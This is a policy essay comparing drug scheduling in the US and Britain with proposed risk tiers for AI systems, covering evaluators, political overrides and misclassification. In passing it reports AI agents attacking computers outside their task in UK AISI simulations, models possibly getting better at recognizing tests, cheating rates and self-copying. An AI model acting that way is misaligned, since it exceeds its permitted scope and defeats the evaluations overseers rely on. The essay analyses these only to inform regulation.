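Britain sorts drugs into Classes A, B and C, which determine the criminal penalties. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 also created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts in fields such as medicine, pharmacy and chemistry. The Home Secretary must consult the council before proposing to add, move or remove a drug, and Parliament must approve the change. The council can also offer advice without being asked.

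The Home Secretary must by law consult the council but is free to reject its advice, and several have done so. Unlike HHS, the council cannot stop a drug from being controlled.

The British arrangement is easy to understand. The experts give their view, usually in a published report, and an elected minister takes responsibility for the decision. The public can see when they disagree. In the United States, a reader of 84 matching decisions cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind. But a British minister risks little by disagreeing publicly if most voters prefer the stricter option, so the duty to consult protects the scientific finding less than making it binding would.

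### Who would evaluate AI systems

AI has several candidates for the scientific role. None has powers equal to those of HHS.

| Evaluator | Access to models | Legal weight of its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full access to their own models | The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents; elsewhere much depends on company policy |
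| UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry | By agreement with developers, sometimes before release | None; it advises developers and the government, and can publish |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | By agreement with developers | None; Congress has not given it power to demand a model or block a release |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | No direct right; it can ask the European Commission to demand information from a developer | It can issue an alert, after which the Commission may investigate but does not have to |

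AI developers know their models best but also have the strongest interest in a favorable result. Drug companies are in the same position, since they pay for and run most trials of their own products. To compensate, the FDA demands the data, asks for further studies and refuses approval if the evidence is poor. An AI developer that tests its own model usually faces no public reviewer with all these powers.

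The two government institutes have the technical skill to evaluate models, but their access depends on companies' goodwill. A company that disliked an institute's findings could offer less access next time. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, which also makes them the hardest models for governments to recall. The US center has downloaded and tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

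The EU panel has the clearest legal role. Its members must be independent of AI developers. They can issue an alert, with reasons, if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model through an interface or its source code, and appoint experts from the panel to help. If the evidence supports it, the Commission can restrict the model or require the developer to reduce the risk. The panel resembles Britain's drug council in that it can raise concerns without being asked, but the Commission may act without consulting it first.

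Suppose an evaluator found, shortly before release, that a new agent often attacked computers outside its task, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's simulations. In Britain or the United States, the institute could warn the developer and the government, but the developer could still legally release the agent unless another law prohibited it. In the EU, the panel could send the Commission an alert and the Commission could open an investigation, but the finding itself would not stop the release there either.

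### What kind of finding should bind

Copying the CSA would not close this gap, because its veto can only stop a drug from being controlled. An AI law built the same way would let scientists block a restriction but not a release. That may be sensible for drugs, where scheduling exposes people to prison and the health department acts as a check on the police. For AI systems that might escape control, the more serious mistake is releasing a dangerous one. The FDA's power to refuse a new medicine is a better model, because it keeps the product off the market until the scientists are satisfied.

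OLC's distinction between findings and conclusions is more useful. A result such as an agent attacking outside targets in 60% of runs is a finding, and a regulator could be required to accept it unless better evidence appeared. An accountable official could decide whether the agent is too hard to control for general sale, which is a judgment about acceptable risk. Lawmakers would do well to state which findings bind and for how long, because the CSA's drafters left that unclear and the agencies were still arguing about it more than fifty years later.

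UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models attacked less, and no official has the job of resolving the dispute. Under a tier system someone would have to settle it, because a milder tier might be justified if the models behave better, but not if they have only become better at recognizing tests. Binding the regulator to the institute's first result would be risky when the tests are so new.

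The choice of department also matters. Critics of DEA worry that an enforcement agency will control too much. The US center is in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American industry, so the natural worry is that it will control too little. UK AISI's ministry is also meant to encourage investment in technology. Moving the evaluators to a security agency might only replace one bias with the other. Fixed budgets, a right to publish and a legal right of access would help wherever the evaluators were housed.

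Speed is the most serious obstacle. Suppose an AI review took 39 months, as HHS's review of the five benzodiazepines did, and open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones. By the time the review finished, anyone could have been downloading models of similar ability for more than two and a half years. Faster work is possible, since UK AISI published a detailed follow-up about three months after its July incident. But that was one investigation of a few models, with the main developer's cooperation. An authority that had to classify every new system, and defend each decision against a developer's lawyers, would need far more staff, a legal deadline, and a rule for what happens to a system during the review.

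## Political override of expert advice

Even when a review is fast and competent, someone other than the reviewers makes the decision. The third premise is that officials follow their evaluators' advice, and DEA's 84 matching decisions suggest that they usually do. An override is a decision by a minister, agency head or legislature that departs from the scientific reviewers' advice. These decision-makers have different duties before acting and face different checks afterwards.

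| Who overrides | Whose advice | What the law requires first | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of DEA | The judge who heard the evidence | Written reasons and substantial evidence | A federal appeals court |
| British Home Secretary | The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs | Consultation, plus Parliament's approval for any change | A later minister, with Parliament's approval |
| US Congress | HHS and DEA | Only the passage of a law | A later Congress or, rarely, a court |

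### MDMA: an agency head and a hearing judge

In the early 1980s, some American psychiatrists used MDMA (ecstasy) in therapy while it spread as a party drug. A Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) witness estimated that street sales rose from 10,000 doses in 1978 to 30,000 a month in 1985. Judge Coffin described the agency's response in *Grinspoon v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1987).

DEA wrote the case for placing MDMA in Schedule I in January 1984 and sent it to HHS in March. The FDA official who handled the request searched the agency's files, found nothing about MDMA, and relied on DEA's document. HHS corrected some typographical errors and agreed with it. The National Institute on Drug Abuse had written in a letter that DEA's evidence did not support abuse potential in animals, but FDA staff never passed the letter on to their superiors.

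Several people asked for a hearing, so the case went to an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence within an agency and recommends a decision. Judge Francis Young heard 33 witnesses and received 95 exhibits. On May 22, 1986, he found that MDMA met none of the three tests for Schedule I. Health professionals had persuaded him that it had an accepted medical use and was safe under supervision, and he did not think the record showed a high potential for abuse. He recommended Schedule III. MAPS, a group that campaigns for psychedelic research, reports in its *Introduction to the Legal Records of the DEA Administrative Law Judge Hearings* that DEA's lawyers then accused Young of bias. The Administrator struck the accusation from the record but rejected the recommendation.

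The DEA administrator put MDMA in Schedule I in November 1986, mainly for a legal reason. He took "accepted medical use" to mean that the FDA had approved a drug for sale, and MDMA had no such approval.

Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA in therapy, successfully challenged the rule, and the court told DEA to reconsider. Coffin explained that a drug can lack FDA approval for reasons unrelated to its medical value, such as a misleading label. Grinspoon had pointed out that nobody could patent MDMA, so no company had a financial reason to apply. Coffin also reasoned that the hearing Congress required would be pointless if the lack of approval settled the question.

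Grinspoon's victory was narrow, however. The court upheld the finding of high abuse potential, and Coffin wrote that judges must defer to the agency on disputed science even where they might have preferred Grinspoon's view. The court also refused to impose Grinspoon's test, which relied on the opinion of the medical community, and left DEA to devise a new one. In February 1988 DEA put MDMA back in Schedule I, with different reasons. Lawrence and Pozen cite that rule as an example of DEA's position that testimonials from patients and doctors have "no scientific merit".

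The Administrator had formally followed his scientific reviewers, because HHS had also recommended Schedule I. But HHS had done hardly any review, and the evidence was tested only at the hearing. This case would still count as a success in a tally of how often DEA agrees with HHS.

MDMA was not the only such case. The Drug Policy Alliance and MAPS studied five disputes and found that the DEA's leaders had overruled the agency's own judges in three. Both groups campaign against the DEA's policies and chose the disputes themselves, so the figure shows that overrides recur but doesn't measure how common they are.

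### Ecstasy and nitrous oxide: ministers and an advisory council

Two decades later, Britain's Advisory Council reviewed the same drug, and in February 2009 it recommended moving ecstasy from Class A, which also contains heroin and cocaine, to Class B. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, refused. She had recently moved cannabis up to Class B, also against the council's advice. That change needed Parliament's approval, but keeping ecstasy in Class A did not require a vote.

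Smith also reprimanded the council's chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, for an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. At King's College London that October, Nutt described the danger of psychosis from cannabis as a "relatively small risk" (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He also considered cannabis, ecstasy and LSD less harmful than alcohol and tobacco.

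Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, demanded Nutt's resignation on October 30. Laurance reported in *Sacked* (2009) that Johnson had "lost confidence" in Nutt's ability to give impartial advice, and that Nutt accused the government of misleading the public. A Home Office spokesman complained that Nutt's comments had damaged efforts to give the public "clear messages" about drugs (Stevenson, *Chief drugs advisor sacked*). Two council members resigned in protest within days, including the chemist Les King, who said Johnson had denied Nutt his right to free speech (The Times, *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking*, 2009).

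Johnson argued in his defense that nobody can both advise a government and campaign against its policy. That objection is fair when an adviser attacks a minister's political choices, but it is weaker against a remark about the risk of psychosis, because the council exists to answer that kind of question.

Professor Nutt's dismissal probably did more harm to the advisory system than the refusal to reclassify ecstasy, because it gave future chairs reason to worry about losing their jobs if they spoke openly. After the refusal, anyone could still compare the council's report with the minister's reasons. UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009) records that the House of Commons science committee asked Johnson to explain himself and published his answer. In 2010 the government adopted principles stating that ministers should respect advisers' academic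 freedom and explain publicly why they depart from scientific advice.

Ministers overrode the council again in 2023. This time the disagreement was public and nobody lost a job over it. It concerned nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which young people were inhaling from small canisters. In March the council advised against controlling it under the Misuse of Drugs Act, because it thought the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm and the controls would burden legitimate users such as caterers. The government made it a Class C drug in November, citing antisocial behavior and litter as well as health.

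### GHB: a legislature and the review process

Congress skipped the rulemaking when it scheduled GHB by statute in 2000, but it had scientific advice. DEA had asked HHS for an evaluation in September 1997. In May 1999, HHS recommended Schedule I for GHB in general and Schedule III for a GHB medicine then in trials, and Congress adopted both recommendations.

Members of Congress had strong reasons to hurry. The House Committee on Commerce's report on the bill, *Hillory J. Farias Date-Rape Prevention Drug Act of 1999* (1999), attributed 32 deaths since 1990 to GHB and recorded a rise in related emergency room visits from 20 in 1992 to 629 in 1996. The sponsors named the bill after a young Texas woman who died after unknowingly swallowing the drug. The DEA probably could not use its emergency power, because that power excludes drugs that have an FDA exemption for trials.

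Almost nobody in Congress objected to scheduling GHB. The House passed the bill by 423 votes to 1 and the final version by 339 to 2, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Date Rape Drug Prevention Bill Sent to President* (2000). The U.S. Congress' *Hillory J. Farias and Samantha Reid Date-Rape Drug Prohibition Act of 2000* (2000) gave the Attorney General 60 days to act and waived the usual findings, HHS evaluation and eight-factor analysis. If the Attorney General missed the deadline, GHB would count as scheduled anyway. DEA issued the order 24 days after the President signed the law. In DEA's *GHB Added to the List of Schedule I Controlled Substances* (2000), the agency's acting head said the placement "sends a strong message" to teenagers.

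The statute also let Congress write controls that were outside the fixed set available to DEA. The company developing the medicine had testified that federal controls would hurt its work, and the committee accepted that the cost of Schedule I vaults could discourage research. Congress therefore allowed lighter security for authorized trials. But the public did not get a hearing like the one on MDMA, where opponents could have challenged the evidence.

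Methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude, is a clearer example of Congress overriding the experts. The FDA had approved it, and everyone accepted that it had a medical use. DEA had no power to put it in Schedule I, which is defined as covering drugs with no accepted medical use. Congress put it there itself in 1984, despite that definition. As the Congressional Research Service notes, courts typically have less scope to review a scheduling law than a DEA rule.

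An agency can also override advice by doing nothing. HHS recommended Schedule III for the anesthetic ketamine in 1981, but DEA did not act until 1999 because it thought it had too little evidence of actual abuse to win in court.

### The pluralism problem

There is a serious case for letting politicians have the last word. Pozen and Lawrence, a former DEA adviser, argue that drug policy raises questions of value that no expert discipline can settle. They call this the pluralism problem.

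Part of the problem is that a drug's danger is hard to measure, because it depends on the dose, the drug's purity, the user's state of mind and the surroundings. Some people have died the first time they took heroin, while others with a clean supply have used it for decades with little harm. Scientists can say that one drug is generally riskier than another, but they can't express a drug's danger in a single number.

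Benefits are even harder to assess. People take drugs to relax, socialize, explore their minds or relieve pain, but the CSA gives weight only to medical use. Lawrence and Pozen point out that the government assigns no value to the other benefits, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency counts recreation and beauty when it values clean water or air. A pharmacologist can estimate how many users will become addicted, but has no special authority to say how much pleasure would justify that number.

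They propose giving the decision to a senior official, preferably in a health department, who answers directly to the President, and opening the process to more people, including those who use the drugs. That is an argument for political accountability, but not for every override. They distrust laws about single drugs, such as the harsh sentencing rules for crack cocaine in the 1980s, because they think such laws have often come from racialized panics or industry lobbying. By their reasoning, Smith had a right to reject the council's advice on ecstasy, but Congress was a poor place to decide on GHB.

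The usual reply is that undisclosed value choices discredit the science. If a minister presents a moral or political preference as a finding about harm, people who know the evidence stop trusting the genuine findings too. Lawrence and Pozen largely agree, and add that experts lose authority in the same way when asked to settle political questions. They quote Adashi, Rajan and Cohen, who argued in *Science* in 2019 that political judgments about drug regulation should be "transparently marked as such".

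By that standard, the MDMA and ecstasy decisions were both poor. DEA's Administrator treated a choice about whose evidence should count as a question about what a phrase meant. The British government wanted drug classes to send a message, and dismissed a scientist who contradicted it as biased. Johnson could have accepted Nutt's view of the harms and said he was keeping ecstasy in Class A to discourage its use. Voters could then have judged the policy without doubting the evidence.

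AI tiers would need the same separation between expert findings and political decisions. An elected government has a better claim than evaluators to decide how much risk is worth accepting for cheaper software or faster medical research, provided that it publishes the evaluators' findings unaltered and says where it departs from their advice.

### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic showed how politics can shape an official label for an AI system. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred using them for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused.

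On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant "supply chain risk", a label that let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for those systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the reasons, which came mostly from a memorandum by an under secretary. He cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights, and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. These were reasons to worry about the supplier, not test results showing that Claude was hard to control.

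Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

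On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case, but said the law in theirs defined the risk more broadly. It covered anyone who might manipulate a product so that it failed to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in every new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to cover hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms, and warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

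The department had a real concern, because an army that builds its operations around a model depends on the company that updates it. It may reasonably want a supplier that will not object to lawful uses. Writing for a conservative policy group, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the department could have addressed its concern by choosing another supplier, without declaring a national security risk.

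On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The government had no body of scientific reviewers to overrule, so this was not an override in the strict sense. The case still matters for AI tiers because controllability was part of the argument. At the hearing in May, one judge in the later majority called the model "unpredictable" and another called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those descriptions fit every leading language model, including any that might replace Claude.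 The dispute was over whether the developer or its military customer should control the model. If lawmakers defined controllability without settling that question, an official could put a system in a strict tier because its developer had refused an order. The wording of the definition also matters, since in the two rulings the broader definition left the Secretary far more discretion.

### Which way override of AI tiers would lean

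In the drug cases, override mostly led to stricter control. MDMA, ecstasy, nitrous oxide and methaqualone all ended up in a higher category than the reviewers or the statutory tests supported. Few voters punish a politician for being too hard on drugs, and the people who would benefit from a milder class are often breaking the law and rarely have a company's support. According to Lawrence and Pozen, the DEA had granted petitions to reschedule a drug only when a pharmaceutical company had filed them.

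When a drug has a large industry behind it, political pressure favors looser control. Congress left alcohol and tobacco out of the Controlled Substances Act. In 2018 it legalized hemp and accidentally opened a national market in drinks and gummies containing THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. The new industry fought off attempts to close the gap for years, until Congress reversed course in a spending bill in late 2025.

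In this respect, AI developers are much more like the hemp and tobacco industries than the therapists who used MDMA. A developer could lose most of the market for a model placed in a high tier, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for a lower one. Military buyers would often press for lower tiers too. A department that dropped a supplier over two restrictions would probably resist a civilian regulator that tried to withdraw a model it relied on. So in ordinary times, ministers who overrode evaluators would most likely place systems too low.

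A serious incident could reverse that quickly. UK AISI's July test caused no known harm, yet the sponsors of a US bill on AI kill switches cited it as proof of urgency. If an AI system killed people, legislators might act as fast, and with as little dissent, as they did on GHB. They would probably target the system in the news, which might not be the hardest to control. They also might not wait to learn whether the cause was the model, its safeguards or the person using it.

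Political override would also be harder to avoid for AI than for drugs. Most substances the DEA schedules are obscure chemicals, and officials have little reason to depart from scientists' advice on them. The top AI tiers would contain a few dozen models at most, nearly all from famous companies with powerful customers. Officials would probably follow their evaluators' advice on minor systems, but they would be more likely to override it on these top-tier models, which most need an impartial ranking.

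## Substances placed in the wrong schedule

A drug or an AI system can end up in the wrong category because of an override, a reviewer's mistake, or new evidence that makes a once-correct placement wrong. The fourth premise behind AI tiers is that officials correct such errors. Checking this premise against the history of drug scheduling requires a definition of "wrong", a word that critics of scheduling use in different senses.

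In the narrowest, legal sense, a drug is in the wrong schedule if the evidence does not support the findings that the statute requires. Some critics instead look at measured harm and expect the most harmful drugs to face the strictest controls. Policy analysts tend to look at the effects of the controls and ask whether people would be better off if the drug were in a different schedule. These tests can give different answers for the same drug. There may also be no right schedule for it. *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist* argues that both the list of schedules and the criteria for assigning drugs to them are incomplete.

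### Two rankings of drug harm

In 2010, a year after the British government dismissed David Nutt, he published a ranking of 20 drugs in *The Lancet* with the chemist Les King and the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips. A panel of experts scored each drug on 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as overdose deaths and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. On each criterion, the panel gave the worst drug 100 points and scored the others relative to it. The panel then weighted the criteria by how much each kind of harm mattered to them, a step that *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* describes as a value judgment. Harm to users received 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%. Tobacco scored 37 for harm to users and 17 for harm to others, so its total was 0.46 × 37 + 0.54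 × 17, or about 26.

*US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman, Davis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for the United States. Seventeen experts met for two days in July 2024 and rated 19 drugs on 18 criteria. The table gives scores for some of the drugs that both panels rated, with their legal status at the time.

| Drug | British class | British score, 2010 | US schedule | US score, 2024 |
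|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | None | 72 | None | 73 |
| Heroin | A | 55 | I | 82 |
| Crack cocaine | A | 54 | II | 83 |
| Methamphetamine | A | 33 | II | 84 |
| Tobacco | None | 26 | None | 35 |
| Cannabis | B | 20 | I | 32 |
| Ecstasy (MDMA) | A | 9 | I | 16 |
| Magic mushrooms | A | 6 | I | 3 |

The scores bear little relation to the law in either country. Broman and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of −0.26 between US schedules and harm scores, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Leaving out alcohol, tobacco and e-cigarettes, which are unscheduled, hardly changes the result, but if MDMA, LSD, ayahuasca and mushrooms are left out as well, the published scores for the other 12 drugs give a correlation of about 0.47. The US schedules therefore match expert opinion moderately well except on psychedelics, although 12 drugs are too few for a precise estimate.

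The British and American scores agree closely, with a correlation of 0.87 for the drugs they share. But the two studies are not independent, because Phillips co-wrote the British one and ran the scoring sessions for the American one. The American organizers also found their experts partly through their own networks, and several of those experts work at centers for psychedelic research.

### What a harm score leaves out

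Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argue that even a perfect ranking could not determine which schedule a drug belongs in. A government chooses between different sets of rules for cocaine, not between cocaine and amphetamine, and a harm score covers only the rules now in force. Some of the harm comes from those rules. For example, small illegal laboratories that make methamphetamine pollute their surroundings, and legal factories would not. The American panel included legal consequences as a criterion, so a harsher law can raise a drug's score. In other cases the law reduces harm by limiting use, so a drug may score low partly because it is banned.

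Caulkins and colleagues also objected that the British panel had measured harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly for society as a whole. As a result, tobacco, with 8.5 million British smokers, scored only about a third higher than GHB, which some 50,000 people used. Phillips later told the American panel that earlier panels had considered the number of users as well as the harm to each. If so, the British scores for tobacco and GHB are even harder to explain.

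Adding up scores can also mislead because a weighted sum does not capture the combination of habit-forming and harmful properties that makes a drug a serious problem. Nobody would need to worry about a habit-forming substance with no ill effects, and a poison with no appeal would kill very few people.

Nutt defended the ranking as imperfect but "good enough to be useful", according to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). He said that every decision on a drug's class already reduces its harms to a single point on a scale. Two Canadian researchers, Fischer and Kendall, sided with him, arguing that governments paid so little attention to evidence that even a flawed ranking would improve policy. Caulkins and colleagues replied that the need for a simple answer does not justify an unsound method. They would give policymakers a table that lists harms separately, with one row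 for a drug under its current legal status and another for the same drug under the proposed status.

Nutt is right that a law with a few fixed categories forces officials to rank drugs. Harm scores are therefore useful for choosing which placements to review. Officials should explain why mushrooms, which score 3, are in the same schedule as heroin, which scores 82. But the scores can't be used to predict what would happen if mushrooms moved to Schedule III. Gray Swan's cheating rates for AI agents have the same limit, because the company measured them under particular instructions and safeguards. A regulator could use them to decide which models to examine first, but not to predict how much safer the public would be if a model moved up a tier.

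### LSD and psilocybin

Congress put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in Schedule I in 1970, and both are still there. Judged by measured harm, that placement is far too high, since the American panel gave LSD 4 points. The legal case against it is more mixed. Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse, which is hard to reconcile with the animal tests on LSD. The finding of no accepted medical use is easier to defend, because FDA has approved neither drug.

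But placing a drug in Schedule I can perpetuate that finding, because the trials that might prove the drug useful become harder to run. *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics* (Angell, 2026) reports that a federal health agency acknowledged in August that Schedule I status had hampered research on psychedelics for decades.

Psilocybin is now much closer to leaving Schedule I, at least as a medicine. In early November 2026, *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (Psychedelic Alpha, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Usona Institute had completed an application to FDA for psilocybin as a treatment for major depression. A week later, the company Compass Pathways completed its own application, for depression that has not responded to other treatments (Kuntz, *NDA Submission Complete*, 2026). FDA has said it supports the development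 of such drugs.

Psilocybin was still unapproved on December 1. Psychedelics Today's *Psychedelic News Briefing* (2026) reports that DEA had just proposed raising the year's psilocybin production quota from 50,000 to 60,000 grams, because an executive order on psychedelic treatments had increased manufacturers' interest in clinical trials. DEA left the LSD quota at 1,200 grams. It has not relaxed its view of psychedelics in general. In September it moved to ban several more, a week after FDA held a public hearing on their medical future (Gorsline, *DEA Moves To Ban Several Psychedelics*, 2026).

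If FDA approves either application, psilocybin will have an accepted medical use and DEA will have to move at least the approved product out of Schedule I, though it could leave the mushrooms there, as Congress did with street GHB. The correction would have taken more than 55 years and would have resulted from trials that developers paid for rather than from an official review of the original decision.

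Whether the long delay did much harm depends on how well the medicines work. Caulkins and colleagues note that the ban on LSD is cheap to enforce because so few people use or sell it. If psilocybin proves as effective as its developers hope, the greater harm would be decades of untreated depression.

### Hydrocodone combinations

Congress put the opioid painkiller hydrocodone in Schedule II, but it put products that combine limited doses of hydrocodone with another medicine, such as acetaminophen, in Schedule III. These combinations, the best known of which is Vicodin, became some of the most commonly prescribed drugs in the country. In 2011 they were involved in more than 100,000 emergency department visits.

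DEA's final rule in the Federal Register (2014) shows how slowly the agencies reconsidered. After receiving a petition, DEA asked HHS for an evaluation in 2004. HHS replied in 2008 that the products should stay in Schedule III. DEA asked again in 2009, with more data. In 2012, Congress told FDA to hold a public meeting, where an expert committee voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II. HHS then concluded that the products had a high potential for abuse and changed its recommendation. The move to Schedule II took effect on October 6, 2014, ten years after DEA's first request.

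The scientific reviewers themselves had recommended the milder schedule, and no politician had overruled them. DEA waited for them to change their minds. A rule that makes scientific findings binding can therefore prolong a mistake as well as prevent one. HHS's reversal also supports the view that the old placement was wrong under the statute's own test. Several commenters argued this more directly, noting that hydrocodone acts the same way as oxycodone and morphine, which were in Schedule II even in combination products.

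The stricter schedule clearly reduced prescribing. A study by Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton compared the 12 months before and after the change. *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* (Walley, 2016) summarizes the results: prescriptions fell by 22% and tablets by 16%, so the average prescription must have grown by about 8%. The ban on refills accounted for about three-quarters of the drop in prescriptions. *Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products* found a 26% fall among commercially insured adults between June 2013 and June 2015, but that period began 16 months before the change, so rescheduling may not explain all of the fall.

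Some patients switched to other drugs. In the first study, prescriptions for other opioid combinations rose by 4.9%, far too little to offset the reduction. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* found a larger switch among older women with early breast cancer. The share using hydrocodone fell from about 55% to 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from 43% to 50%. *Opioid deprescribing*, a 2025 review, cautions that patients who lose access to one opioid may turn to equally or more harmful substitutes, including illicit ones.

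Walley points out that the study by Jones and colleagues did not examine pain treatment, addiction or overdoses. Rescheduling hydrocodone combinations was correct under the statute and reduced the supply of tablets, but these studies do not show that it saved lives. Of the 35 patients who commented on DEA's proposal, 32 opposed it.

Hydrocodone took a decade to move to a stricter schedule, while LSD and psilocybin have not moved to a looser one in more than five decades. Stevens and Measham, two British drug policy researchers, describe a similar "ratchet" in British law, in which research can justify tougher controls but rarely milder ones. However, we can't tell from a few famous drugs how often officials make mistakes. *Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs* (Coulson and Caulkins, 2012) identified 63 substances that had emerged since 1971, and most people have never heard of most of them.

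### Alcohol and tobacco

Alcohol and tobacco are the largest mismatch between US scheduling and measured harm. The CSA excludes them by name, so no official has ever had to make the findings that scheduling requires. Without the exclusion, the DEA would struggle to explain why alcohol does not belong in Schedule I, since it has a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use as a drink.

Few people who accept alcohol's high score want to ban it. Caulkins and colleagues argue that keeping a ban on a rarely used drug is much easier than imposing one on a drug that is already popular. Alcohol has tens of millions of users in the United States, and the ban of the 1920s led to gang violence. Leaving alcohol out of Schedule I was sensible when judged against the effects of banning it.

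That does not justify leaving it out of the Act altogether, but Congress had not created a suitable schedule for it. Every schedule either bans ordinary use or limits use to medicine. Other laws have since discouraged tobacco use through advertising bans, higher prices and health warnings. Broman and colleagues credit such measures with helping to reduce the share of Americans who smoke daily or almost daily from 20.9% in 2005 to 11.5% in 2021. A schedule that allowed sales to adults under those conditions might have covered alcohol and tobacco from the start. AI legislators could repeat the omission if their mildest regulated tier were so demanding that they had to exempt popular products from the law.

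### Errors in a test of AI systems

Even a good test will put some systems in the wrong tier. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 are hard to control. The test catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The authority therefore restricts 18 of the hard-to-control systems, misses 2 and wrongly restricts 49 others. Only 18 of the 67 systems it restricts, or about 27%, belong in the strict tier. Hard-to-control systems are so rare in this example that even a 5% error rate on the rest produces more false flags than correct ones.

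Testing only the most capable systems would reduce the number wrongly restricted. If all 20 dangerous systems were among the 200 most capable, the authority would still catch 18 but wrongly restrict only 9. A compute threshold could serve as this first filter, even though compute is a poor measure of controllability. The authority could also test every flagged system a second time and restrict only those that failed twice. If the two results were independent, the number of wrongly restricted systems would fall from 49 to 2 or 3, but the authority would miss about 4 dangerous systems instead of 2. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a test that misclassifies an unusual system once will probably do so again.

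Whether to use the test at all depends on how the two kinds of error compare.

| Policy | Dangerous systems released | Ordinary systems restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Restrict the systems that the test flags | 2 | 49 |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 980 |

Compared with restricting nothing, using the test keeps 18 dangerous systems off the market but wrongly restricts 49 ordinary ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous system does more than 49 ÷ 18, or about 2.7, times as much harm as restricting an ordinary one. Restricting all 1,000 systems would also stop the 2 dangerous ones that the test misses, but it would wrongly restrict another 931 ordinary ones. It is the better policy if releasing a dangerous system does more than about 465 times as much harm as restricting an ordinary one.

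For ordinary coding agents, a missed system might do only a few times as much harm as a wrongful restriction. For systems that could copy themselves beyond recall, the ratio could easily exceed 465, and this is in effect the argument for banning the most advanced AI. Nobody has a good estimate of the ratio. The 90% figure is also optimistic if some systems can recognize a test, and the missed systems would then tend to be those best at hiding their behavior.

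Releasing a dangerous powerful system is probably a worse mistake than restricting a safe one, because it is harder to reverse. A regulator can lift a mistaken restriction after a second review but cannot recall open weights. Large developers would also appeal against strict placements, while nobody would have a comparable incentive to appeal against lenient ones. Still, wrongful restrictions would delay useful work and fall hardest on small developers who could not afford an appeal. An authority that was wrong about 49 of every 67 systems it restricted might also lose the political support it needed to restrict the other 18.

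### Exempting products already in use

The most likely early mistake in an AI law is to exempt products that people already depend on. The substances treated too leniently for longest were alcohol, tobacco and a very common painkiller, all of which had many lawful users, unlike psilocybin and LSD. The leading AI agents already meet the Future of Life Institute's definition of Tier 3, so a legislature that adopted the scheme as written would have to order them off the market until their developers could prove them safe. Businesses that rely on those agents would object at once. The easiest compromise would be to exempt existing systems, and lawmakers could defend the exemption, as they can with alcohol, by pointing to the disruption a sudden ban would cause.

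The EU has made a mild and temporary version of this compromise. Its AI Act gives developers two more years to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were on the market before August 2, 2025. The deadline avoids the main fault of the alcohol exemption, which is that it has no end date.

AI products also change faster than alcohol does. If a law exempted only the version on sale when it took effect, the exemption would mostly stop mattering as developers replaced that version. If the law exempted a named product and its updates, a developer could add abilities for years without review. Open-weight models would need separate treatment because their old versions stay in circulation.

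## Changing a classification: cannabis from 1970 to 2026

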